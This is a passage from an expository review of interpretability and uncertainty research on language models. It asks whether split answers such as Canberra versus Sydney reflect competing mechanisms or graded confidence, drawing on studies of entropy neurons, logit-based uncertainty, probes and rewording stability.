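In the wolf example, "sun" correctly describes the picture and "moon" is what people usually write. Neither fact is uncertain, so the model only has to settle which word the sentence calls for. The word "Redefine" creates a similar problem, because someone who follows the instruction should answer "Google". The researchers who tested false capitals call their task ambiguous. A model could be certain that Apple developed the iPhone and that the prompt names Google, but only 60% sure that the next word should follow the prompt. It would then split its probability 60–40 between "Google" and "Apple" without doubting who developed the iPhone.

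Instructions have a large effect on more recent models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 100 questions, each accompanied by a sentence giving a false answer. When the instructions said to rely only on that sentence, every model followed it essentially every time. When they said to rely on the model's own knowledge, the rate of following it fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3. The false sentences were the same under both instructions, so evidence about the facts can't explain the difference. The effect is far too large to be noise, but the study is a preprint by a single author and recorded only the answers given at temperature 0, without probabilities or internal measurements.

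Ambiguity explains less in GPT-2 small. If that model had understood the instruction, replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" should have produced more true answers. In the replication, the share of true answers instead fell slightly, from 5.0% to 3.4%. Turning the repeated sentence into a question raised the share to 49.8%, roughly as much as boosting the two heads did, even though the prompt still contained "Redefine". GPT-2 small seems to have been completing a repeated sentence, largely regardless of the instruction. The strength of its copying thus depended on the form of the sentence, which has no bearing on who developed the iPhone. This fits the conflict reading well, but the evidence comes from only one small, early model.

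In the newer models, resistance to a false sentence depends partly on how well known the fact is. Jeripity Venkata had the models answer each question and then showed them the false sentence in the next turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer for 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 72% of those about popular ones, and Llama 4 Maverick did so for 85% and 54%. In another version, the message containing the false sentence also reminded the models of their earlier answer. Llama 4 Maverick then gave way 83% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 57% of the time when it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference between the two cases.

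These results fit a model with degrees of belief, which should give up a well-supported answer less readily. They also fit a recall mechanism that grows stronger with practice, so they can't show that the model has a credence. They do count against a version of the conflict reading in which a mechanism's influence on the answer is unrelated to its reliability, at least for the model whose resistance to changing its answer rose with its accuracy.

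The evidence on the plausibility of the false answer is less consistent. Some of the false sentences that Llama 4 Maverick rejected were absurd, such as one saying that an Assyrian king was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. But the older models that Ortu and colleagues tested favoured the true answer more often when the false one was similar to it in meaning. If similar answers are also more plausible substitutes, a model that weighed the evidence should have accepted those false statements more readily. Similarity between words is only a rough guide to plausibility, though, so this result weakly suggests that the older models weren't weighing the evidence.

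### How many mechanisms are there?

The conflict reading depends on being able to tell one mechanism from another. Researchers often try to do this by looking for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that can perform a task without the rest of the network. However, two circuits made of different parts may not be two separate mechanisms.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that this can be a mistake. Their main task was pure copying. Given a sequence such as "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model has to produce "D". They divided the vocabulary into four groups by how common each token was in the training text, and added a fifth set of tokens sampled by frequency. An automatic search looked for a circuit for each set, three times in each of five Pythia models. The 75 resulting circuits differed in their connections, and those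 for rare tokens were consistently larger, as if the models copied rare and common tokens differently.

But circuits found with one group of tokens worked well on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Internal states from one group could also replace those from another. Even repeated searches with the same group of tokens returned different circuits that did the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that such a search picks one of many equally good circuits, and that finding different parts is not enough to show that the mechanisms differ. Their tests could have missed very small differences in function, or differences between features within a single component.

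They also checked that their method could detect two mechanisms when there were two. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, removing components showed that copying and recall depended on different groups of components, and the search correctly found circuits that differed in both parts and function. Copying and recall can therefore be separate mechanisms in a transformer, though the head that Li, Chen and Tong constructed shows that they need not be.

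Counting components can therefore give the wrong number of mechanisms, because different components may do the same job and one component may do two. The count in GPT-2 small also depends on how we group the components. Several heads copy "Google", two others suppress it, and other components recall "Apple". These could count as three mechanisms, or as two if suppressing "Google" counts as support for "Apple".

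A functional test gives a more definite answer. If removing one group of components impaired copying but not recall, and removing another did the reverse, there would be good reason to count two mechanisms. The equivalent test for Canberra and Sydney would need many countries whose capital is not their best-known city, and a prompt that mentions neither city. One intervention would have to lower the capitals' scores without changing those of the famous cities, and another would have to do the reverse. Both would have to work on countries that were not used to choose the components. If no intervention could separate the two, the model might have a single recall process that gives both cities similar scores, in which case only the answers would be in conflict.

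## Can internal signals separate conflict from ignorance?

A split answer has a leader, the most probable option, and a spread, which is how evenly the probability is shared. In the Australian example, Canberra leads, and the two cities share the probability fairly evenly. On the conflict reading, the balance between competing mechanisms determines both the leader and the spread, and nothing in the network sets the spread separately. Evidence that the network could adjust the spread without changing the leader, and did so according to how likely it was to be right, would therefore support the credence reading. People's confidence works this way. Someone who answers Canberra and then learns that they got half of their last ten geography questions wrong should become less sure, but has no new reason to prefer Sydney.

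Internal signals might also show why the probabilities are close. The model's mechanisms may strongly favor opposing answers, which is conflict, or the model may have hardly any evidence for either answer, which here counts as ignorance.

### Neurons that change the spread

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and other models of that period. These neurons, which are single units of an MLP layer, seem to control the model's confidence. They change the output's entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, while mostly leaving the top answer alone.

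Each neuron in the last MLP layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. For most neurons, this vector raises some logits and lowers others. Entropy neurons in GPT-2 small have unusually long vectors, yet these change all logits by almost the same amount. The unembedding matrix turns the model's 768-dimensional residual stream into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the stream hardly affect the result. The vectors of entropy neurons lie almost entirely along those directions.

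The vector's length still matters because it increases the stream's size, ρ. The final normalisation then shrinks all differences between logits, as a higher temperature would. As an exaggerated example, suppose Canberra leads by 1.0 in log-odds, which gives it a probability of 73%. A neuron that made the stream 2.5 times as large would shrink the lead to 0.4 and the probability to 60%.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, one at a time, with their averages. They measured how much this changed the model's loss on 25,600 tokens of web text, then repeated the measurement with ρ fixed at its original value. Fixing ρ removed a substantial part of the effect for the entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating certain neurons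 in the last layer changed the entropy but rarely changed which token was most likely.

One neuron in GPT-2 small had an especially large effect on the model's confidence when text was repeated. The researchers showed the model 100-token passages, each twice in a row. During the second copy, the model can predict the next token by copying, so it becomes very confident. When the researchers kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-copy average, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron normally keeps the model less certain than its other components would make it.

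Training can produce such a neuron because confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Suppose there are two candidate tokens and one leads by 4 nats, giving it a probability of 98%. Halving the lead to 2 nats lowers the probability to 88%. This adds about 0.11 to the loss if the leading token is right and subtracts about 1.89 if it is wrong, so flattening the distribution lowers the average loss whenever the model would be wrong more than about 5% of the time. The neuron's measured effects fit this pattern. It slightly raises the loss on correct predictions and prevents large losses on confident mistakes, such as one case where the model gave "otherapy" a very high probability of following "Mes".

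Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. Models tend to fall back on those frequencies when they are uncertain. The neuron they examined most closely, in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, brought the output closer to the frequencies by promoting rare tokens, because the model on average predicted common ones too often. A loss of confidence may therefore not favour "Sydney" over "Canberra", even though "Sydney" is the more common word. If it did, the effect would look just like that of a mechanism that promotes famous cities.

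### How far this supports a credence

Entropy neurons are evidence against a simple version of the conflict reading, in which only the strengths of two pushes determine the 60%. They would also be an easy way for training to produce the confidence adjustments that Nakkiran and colleagues expect. If a separate control sets part of the spread, the 60% on Canberra could be a larger lead that the network has reduced because it is often wrong in similar cases.

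Whether this happens depends on what activates the neurons. In the repeated passages, the signal came from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. The researchers effectively switched these heads off by making them attend to the first token of the passage. Switching off one head substantially reduced the neuron's activation, and switching off two more brought it close to its level in the first copy. So the neuron was responding to the model's copying. Lowering confidence whenever the model copies is sensible as a general rule, but defending the credence reading requires a control that responds when the model's memory of a particular fact is unreliable, which the experiments on repeated text don't show.

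A model could have both a control over the spread and two competing mechanisms. Canberra's lead could be the difference between how strongly each mechanism promotes its answer, which the final normalisation then shrinks. The combined reading fits this arrangement best, since the mechanisms would determine which answer leads and the neurons would help match the size of the lead to the model's reliability.

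### The same neurons when prompt and memory disagree

Since induction heads activate an entropy neuron, entropy neurons might affect whether a model copies a false statement or answers from memory. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They selected 12 entropy neurons in the last layer of Phi-1.5, less than 0.2% of that layer's neurons, and replaced their activations with averages.

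The table gives the percentage of answers that came from each source after the ablation. The figures in brackets are averages for 100 random sets of 12 other neurons.

| Source of original answer | Prompt, after ablation | Memory, after ablation | Neither, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 99.5 (99.8) | 0.3 (0.1) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| Memory | 0.4 (0.2) | 99.5 (99.7) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| Neither | 2.5 (0.3) | 1.1 (0.2) | 96.4 (99.5) |

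Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. Ablating these neurons changed more answers than about 99% of random ablations in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, though the effect was less distinctive in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. But in Phi-1.5, the main shift towards the prompt was among answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's memory. Only 0.4% of remembered answers became copied ones, and 0.3% of copied answers became remembered ones. The neurons therefore had little influence on the conflict between prompt and memory in that model.

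The few changed answers still matter, because a mechanism that controlled only the spread would never change the top answer. No later component can react to a neuron in the last layer, so the changes have only two possible causes. The neurons may write small amounts directly to the logits. In models that add a fixed bias after the normalisation, changing ρ also changes how much the pushes count relative to that bias. Both effects would mainly change the answer when two candidates are nearly tied, so the separation between choice and spread is good on most prompts but least reliable for split answers. The study counted changed answers, so it doesn't show how much the ablation moved the probabilities on prompts where the answer stayed the same.

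### Accuracy information that stated confidence lacks

A control that matched the spread to the model's reliability would need information about that reliability. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They sampled 50 answers to each question, using prompts that didn't mention confidence, and calculated the share that were right. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of right answers when they grouped questions by accuracy.

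A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked how sure it was. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). This suggests that the stated confidence leaves out much of what the activations contain about accuracy. But a cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and two probes with perpendicular weights can still make similar predictions if the activations vary along both directions together.

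The relation between stated confidence and accuracy in the model's activations also changed with the prompt. Miao and Ungar compared average activations for high and low stated confidence to get one direction, and for high and low accuracy to get another. The cosine similarity between the two directions was as high as 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem in the same response. The model's stated confidence therefore depends a good deal on what else it is doing.

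Adding a vector for high or low confidence to Mistral-7B's activations moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. When the model was also solving the problems, however, stronger steering made its answers less accurate, so the vector changed more than confidence.

None of this shows that the activations contain information about accuracy that the output probabilities lack. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.60, it will be right in about 60% of samples, so the first probe has to predict roughly the output probability of the right answer. The same activations produce the model's answer, so it isn't surprising that a probe can partly predict that probability. The result is more interesting for problems that take several steps, where the model's chance of success can't be read from the probability of its next token.

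Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts of world events were correct. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, whose developers had used reinforcement learning to train it for forecasting. The probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, both for this model and for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. Some of this advantage probably comes from training the probes on thousands of known outcomes, which puts their probabilities on the right scale.

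Their experiments with evidence are more relevant to whether the model has a credence. The researchers removed news articles from the prompts to see what changed. In 23% of the cases where a removal strongly affected the forecast, the model's written reasoning didn't reflect the change. Changes in the probes' readings had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the model's behaviour, compared with 0.22 for changes in the written reasoning. The credence interpretation requires an internal quantity that changes with relevant evidence, and the probes' readings changed even when the written reasoning didn't reflect it. But a balance between competing mechanisms could change in the same way if each article strengthened one of them.

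Sarfati and colleagues also forced a larger model from the same family to answer before reasoning. Its answer and confidence were mostly the same as those it gave after reasoning. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* left open whether a degree of belief exists before a model starts to reason in writing. In this model at least, the confidence seems to exist before the written reasoning begins.

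### Do large logits mean strong evidence?

Accuracy probes estimate how likely a model is to be right, so they would give similar readings for conflict and ignorance if the model were equally unreliable in both. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, propose a way to tell such cases apart. They argue that softmax discards the strength of the evidence. For example, a model may give each of three answers to a question a third of the probability whether it saw each answer once in training or 1,000 times.

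Their method treats the logits themselves as amounts of evidence. It takes the *K* tokens with the largest logits and uses those logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of probabilities. The parameters work much like counts of observations, and larger ones indicate that the underlying probabilities are known more precisely:

$$\alpha_k = z_k, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

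From these, Ma and colleagues calculate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high when several tokens have similar amounts of evidence, and epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high when there is little evidence in total:

$$\text{AU} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_k+1) - \psi(\alpha_0+1)\big), \qquad \text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large values. Under this method, high AU with high EU means "I do not know", and high AU with low EU means "I know more than one answer". When AU is low, one token stands out. Low EU then means that much evidence supports that token, while high EU means the model is only suggesting it.

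In the earlier conflict example, the logits are 2.4 for Canberra and 2.0 for Sydney, so EU is 2/6.4, or about 0.31. In the weak-evidence example, the logits are 0.4 and 0, so EU is 2/2.4, or about 0.83. Softmax gives 60–40 in both cases, so the method appears to detect a difference that is lost in the probabilities.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA with six Llama models. They scored each response by its least reliable tokens, where a token's reliability is 1/(AU × EU). They then measured how well these scores separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The method reached 69.7% to 79.8%, 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points better than entropy, the best alternative for every model. In another test, the models named one or two emotions expressed in a tweet.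 Using EU to decide when to give a second answer worked better than using probability or entropy. For example, the normalised score of LLaMA2 13B rose from 74.9% to 86.2%.

A basic objection to reading evidence from the size of logits is that adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. If some component added 2.0 to both cities' logits in the weak-evidence case, they would become 2.4 and 2.0, exactly as in the conflict case. EU would fall from 0.83 to 0.31 even though the model had learned nothing about Australia.

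Ma and colleagues anticipate this objection. They rewrite the loss as a sum of several terms, one of which resembles the loss used to train networks that estimate evidence, while others restrain the size of the logits. They argue that the absolute size therefore affects optimisation even though it doesn't affect the probabilities. But however one divides up the loss, the total stays the same under a uniform shift. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is

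$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. These derivatives add up to zero across the vocabulary, so the loss never directly rewards a higher or lower average logit. In a real network the logits depend on shared parameters, and their average could still drift upwards for familiar questions. The good results suggest that the size of the logits may carry some information in these Llama models. That would be a side effect of training, and it could differ from one model to the next.

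Subtracting the average logit could avoid the objection, since only a token's advantage over the rest of the vocabulary would then count as evidence. But differences between logits equal differences between log-probabilities, so that advantage can be calculated from the full list of output probabilities, and softmax would not have discarded any evidence. A model that was ignorant about Australia might spread some probability over Melbourne, Perth and many other cities, while a model with two strong memories would not, and this difference could be seen in the output probabilities without a theory of evidence.

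Even if large logits did mean strong evidence, the method wouldn't identify a conflict. It was designed for cases where several continuations are acceptable. When asked to name any one president, for example, LLaMA-2 gave its top name a probability of only 0.377 because it could name so many. Ma and colleagues treat high AU with low EU as a sign of a reliable response. But Australia has only one capital, so strong evidence for both cities would mean that one of the model's sources is wrong. AU and EU would look the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires knowing how many correct answers the question has.

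Later work applies the same formulas to models whose logits are not available. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, train a small model to imitate a large model's responses, then calculate AU and EU from the small model's logits. They report better error detection than earlier methods for such models. However, the small model learns only from text, so it has no access to the size of the large model's logits. Its scores may help to predict errors, but they can't show how much evidence the large model has.

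### A direction for conflicting evidence

In *U-Space* (October 2026), Braun, Loose and colleagues try to identify sources of uncertainty from the activations in the middle of the network. They use a recent tool called the Jacobian lens, which averages, over many texts, how a small change in an intermediate layer affects the final layer. This gives every word in the vocabulary a direction in the intermediate layer, and moving the activations along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word.

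The researchers sorted published lists of words that express doubt or certainty into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The words for conflicting evidence include "contradictory", "inconsistent" and "controversial". For each category, they averaged the directions of the doubt words and subtracted the average for the certainty words. They then made the four resulting directions perpendicular, so that a model's activations have a separate coordinate for each category.

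To get an overall score, the researchers read the coordinates at the point where the model finishes its reasoning, combined them into one number and multiplied it by the average entropy of the reasoning tokens. They tested this score on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, with 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone reached an average AUROC of 68.6%. The researchers therefore also compared responses of similar length, which reduced the AUROC of length alone to 52.4%.

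| Model | U-Space score | Entropy alone | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 68.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 71.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Magistral Small | 68.3% | 62.6% | 63.6% |

The improvement over entropy means the activations contain some information about errors that the spread of the token probabilities lacks. This is better evidence than the accuracy probes provide, because the method is compared with output probabilities and uses no correctness labels. Braun and colleagues also cite earlier findings that the confidence a model expresses in words predicts when it will decline to answer, independently of the confidence in its probabilities. A model may therefore have more than one quantity that works like confidence, and the one that guides its choices need not be the one that produces a 60–40 split.

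But the scores pool all four categories, so they don't isolate conflict. A separate check comes closer. The researchers wrote 12 pairs of prompts per category, avoiding words for uncertainty. In one pair, a ledger gave an account's opening balance as 4,200 pounds, and an audited statement gave either 3,900 or the same 4,200. They averaged the difference in Qwen3.5's activations between the two versions and looked for the words associated with it. For disagreeing sources, these included "controversial" and "contentious". For missing information, such as an unrecorded handling charge, most meant "cannot" or "unable to" in various languages.

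Qwen3.5 evidently represents a disagreement between sources differently from a missing number. But the directions for ambiguity, conflict and incompleteness overlapped considerably, with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65. The four coordinates of U-Space are perpendicular only because the researchers constructed them that way.

Representing a conflict is also different from having one. In the accounting example, the prompt describes two sources that disagree, and the model represents that disagreement. In the Australian example, the prompt describes no disagreement. If one mechanism promotes Canberra and another promotes Sydney, the network might not represent their disagreement anywhere, just as a person can hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. A low reading for conflicting evidence would therefore not rule out competing mechanisms, and a high reading might only mean that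 people argue about the question.

Adding one of the directions to the activations made the models give hesitant answers even to simple questions, so the directions can influence behaviour. But because they come from words for doubt, adding them may do little more than make the models more likely to write such words.

Testing whether the coordinate for conflicting evidence detects competing mechanisms would require split answers whose causes were already known from ablation. Some would come from mechanisms pushing strongly toward different answers and others from weak evidence, with the same output probabilities in both groups. If the coordinate were higher in the first group, it would be tracking conflict, as its name suggests.

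### How strong a push changes the answer?

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, propose measuring how easily an intervention changes the model's answer. Their study, also from October 2026, uses the Jacobian lens too. Just before the model answers, they read the most prominent word in each of the last ten layers and take the one that appears most often. They then add that word's direction to the activations in all ten layers, or subtract it, in steps equal to 1% of the activations' size. The smallest strength α that changes the meaning of the answer is the "causal robustness margin":

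$$\alpha^* = \min\{\,|\alpha| : \text{the steered answer differs from the original}\,\}$$

The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on five sets of questions. Right answers had a larger average margin than wrong ones in all 15 combinations of model and question set. For Llama on TriviaQA, for example, the average was 0.151 for right answers and 0.047 for wrong ones. The margin's AUROC for detecting wrong answers ranged from 55.8% to 75.1%.

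It was weak on TruthfulQA, at 57% to 58%, where wrong answers also had fairly large margins. A model that had absorbed a common misconception, such as Sydney being Australia's capital, might keep giving that answer under considerable steering. A large margin shows that an answer is hard to dislodge, but the model may still lack good evidence for it.

The margin partly reflects the output probabilities. It tended to be larger when repeated samples agreed and when token entropy was low. Still, combining it with the agreement between ten samples improved the detection of wrong answers, such as from 65.3% to 75.2% for Gemma on TriviaQA. One possible reason is that the margin can distinguish a probability of 0.97 from one of 0.999, which ten samples can't. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, adding the margin to measures based on token probability or entropy made detection slightly worse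 in all three models.

Komanduri and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on facts about people, places and other entities. Llama's accuracy on questions about those entities rose from 11.1% to 55.4%, and its average margin rose from 0.042 to 0.060. On the questions it got right only after fine-tuning, the margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072. Its average margin on untrained entities fell slightly. This fits the idea that learning a fact strengthens whatever supports the answer. The effect was less specific in Qwen, whose margins rose almost as much on untrained entities as on trained ones.

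A small margin can't distinguish conflict from ignorance, at least when the intervention acts directly on the answer's logit. Canberra leads by 0.4 in both the conflict case and the weak-evidence case, so adding 0.5 to Sydney's logit lowers Canberra to 48% and puts Sydney ahead in both. Entropy neurons don't separate the cases either, since doubling the logits raises Canberra to 69% in both.

Steering in ten layers is less direct than adding to a logit, and later components could respond differently when two strong mechanisms are active. The measured margins could therefore, in principle, differ between conflict and ignorance. But Komanduri and colleagues did not sort their questions by the cause of the uncertainty, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

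Ablation separates the two, as the earlier arithmetic showed. A threshold can also separate them if it measures how much an existing contribution must be weakened to produce a tie. In the conflict case, reducing Canberra's push by 17%, from 2.4 to 2.0, produces a tie, while the weak-evidence case requires removing the push completely. Repeating one of the answers in the prompt is a rougher test that requires no access to the network's components. To measure the threshold itself, researchers would have to find the components behind each push and check that the result wasn't due to counterweights responding to the change.

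## What do repeated sampling and rewording reveal?

Anyone who can use a model can ask it the same question many times or reword the question, without access to the model's internals. Repeating the question in the same words reveals less than one might expect.

For a fixed prompt, a model carries out the same computation each time, so if it gives Canberra a probability of 0.60 on one run, it does so on every run. A random draw then picks the city. One-token answers to the same prompt are therefore independent draws from a single distribution. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) also treats them this way. More draws only reduce the sampling error, with the standard error of Canberra's share falling from about 5 percentage points after 100 draws to 1.5 after 1,000. They don't show how the 60% arose.

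The model adds up the effects of both mechanisms on every run, and the runs differ only in the random number used to pick the answer. So if the model answers Canberra in six runs out of ten, it doesn't mean that the mechanism for Canberra overrode the other one in those six runs.

Numerical noise is a small exception, because the software that runs a model can produce different results from the same input. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, repeated prompts with random sampling switched off. In 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, the answer was right in one run and wrong in another.

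*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly uses the spread of one model's resampled answers to measure only how unpredictable that model's response is. It compares different models to measure a separate uncertainty about whether that model was the right one to ask.

### How sampling settings change the shares

The observed shares also depend on sampling settings, which don't change what the model has learned. Temperature *T* raises the odds to the power 1/*T*, so odds of 1.5 to 1 for Canberra become 1.5^(1/*T*) to 1. Many systems also truncate the distribution before drawing from it. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

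| Setting | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 66% | 34% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Temperature 0 (always the likeliest token) | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.5 | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, top-p sampling discards Sydney because Canberra's 0.60 already exceeds 0.5. Settings are usually milder in practice. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) gives the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models as a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. These would turn a 60–40 split into 66–34.

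For one-token answers, multiplying the log-odds of the observed shares by the temperature *T* undoes the temperature's effect. This does not work for longer answers, because the temperature acts on every token. No correction can recover an answer that truncation has removed.

### Steady and changeable splits

Rewording is more informative than resampling because a new wording makes the network do a new computation. Suppose two models each answer ten wordings of the question about Australia's capital. The first gives Canberra a probability of 0.60 every time. The second gives it 0.98 for six wordings and 0.03 for the other four. Both average 0.60, but only the first resembles someone who is 60% sure. The second is almost certain each time, and the wording determines which city it is certain about.

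To tell the two models apart, one has to ask each wording several times, because with a single ask per wording both would name Canberra about six times in ten. The table shows how often two answers would disagree under repeated sampling.

| | Two answers to the same wording | Two answers to different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 48% | 48% |
| Changeable model | 5% | 53% |

Faghih and colleagues made this comparison with four models and about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and the models answered each wording five times at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to different wordings differed in correctness significantly more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeated answers. The exception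 was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of the questions right, so its correctness had little room to vary.

So these models were not steady in the sense of the example. But the rates are averages over whole datasets, including questions that a model always gets right, so they don't show how changeable the models are on split answers. They also count only changes between right and wrong, so a switch from one wrong answer to another, such as from Sydney to Melbourne, would not add to them.

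In their main experiments, Faghih and colleagues turned off random sampling and called a question brittle for a model if the model answered some wordings correctly and others incorrectly. The median share of brittle questions was 55% on TruthfulQA and 37% on MMLU. The steady model would always answer Canberra under these conditions, so the question would not be brittle for it. For short answers, a question is brittle when the leading answer changes with the wording, even if that answer's probability only falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

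Most of this doesn't show up in average scores. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording TruthfulQA questions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 76.3% to 73.7%. Faghih and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average accuracy across wordings of MMLU questions, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 percentage points more likely to get five out of five wordings right and 9.3 points less likely to get at least one right.

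Stronger models may answer more consistently when a question is reworded. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini answered rephrased yes-or-no questions almost entirely one way, while weaker models such as Llama 3.1 split closer to evenly. Models' stated confidence also seems fairly stable. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 queries and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the two sets of scores. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a robustness score for stated confidence averaged 0.986 when the request for an answer changed and 0.913 when the request for confidence changed. However, a high correlation doesn't rule out a uniform shift, since a model that added 0.2 to every score under one wording would still have a correlation of 1.

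### Can rewording identify conflict?

A model's answers may change with the wording because its mechanisms conflict, but also because it mirrors different kinds of text or misunderstands some of the wordings. Some supposed paraphrases may also change the question. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, other language models judged whether the wordings were equivalent, and human annotators disagreed with 2% to 3% of the judgements they checked.

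A steady 0.60 wouldn't rule out conflict either. If the words "Australia" and "capital" are what activate both mechanisms, every sensible wording will contain them and produce the same balance.

Choosing rewordings to target the suspected mechanism would make the test more informative. If certain wordings moved probability from Canberra to Sydney, from Ottawa to Toronto and from Wellington to Auckland, a mechanism that favours well-known cities would be a plausible cause. If that were the cause, the same wordings should have little effect on answers about countries such as France, where the capital is also the best-known city. A wording that merely confused the model should make it less accurate on France too.

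The names for the two kinds of variation also cause confusion. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) uses rewordings to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and repeated answers to capture the randomness of sampling. That rule would classify all of the steady model's uncertainty as sampling randomness, even though the model doesn't know the capital of Australia. Disagreement between wordings shows that an answer is fragile, but a model that doesn't know the answer can also give the same mix of answers to every wording.

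### A graded measure of stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, keep the wording fixed and vary what else the model has to consider. Their idea comes from a theory in philosophy on which a belief is stable if it survives the assumption of anything else the believer doesn't reject. They turn this all-or-nothing condition into a fraction. For a claim *P* that the model believes,

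$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of other claims } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of other claims } x}$$

The other claims are all those in the same dataset that the model doesn't disbelieve. If the model's belief in "Oslo is in Norway" stays above the threshold *t* under 90 of 100 such assumptions, its stability is 0.9.

To get the probabilities, the researchers trained probes on the model's activations to classify statements as true, false or neither. They counted a statement as believed if the probe classified it as true, and set *t* to the lowest probability of truth among the believed statements. They estimated Pr(*P* | *x*) by giving the model a sentence of the form "Given *x*, *P*" and applying a second probe.

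In tests of 12 instruction-tuned models, the typical model's average stability was 0.88 for claims about city locations, 0.71 for medical treatments and 0.74 for word definitions. A claim's probability predicted only 39% to 47% of the variation in its stability, so claims with similar probabilities can differ in stability.

Dies and colleagues then paired claims that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the models on each claim three times, as a disagreeing user might. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the probability of the model's original answer moved more, on average, for the less stable claim. The effects were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, included zero in 24, and was entirely below zero in one.

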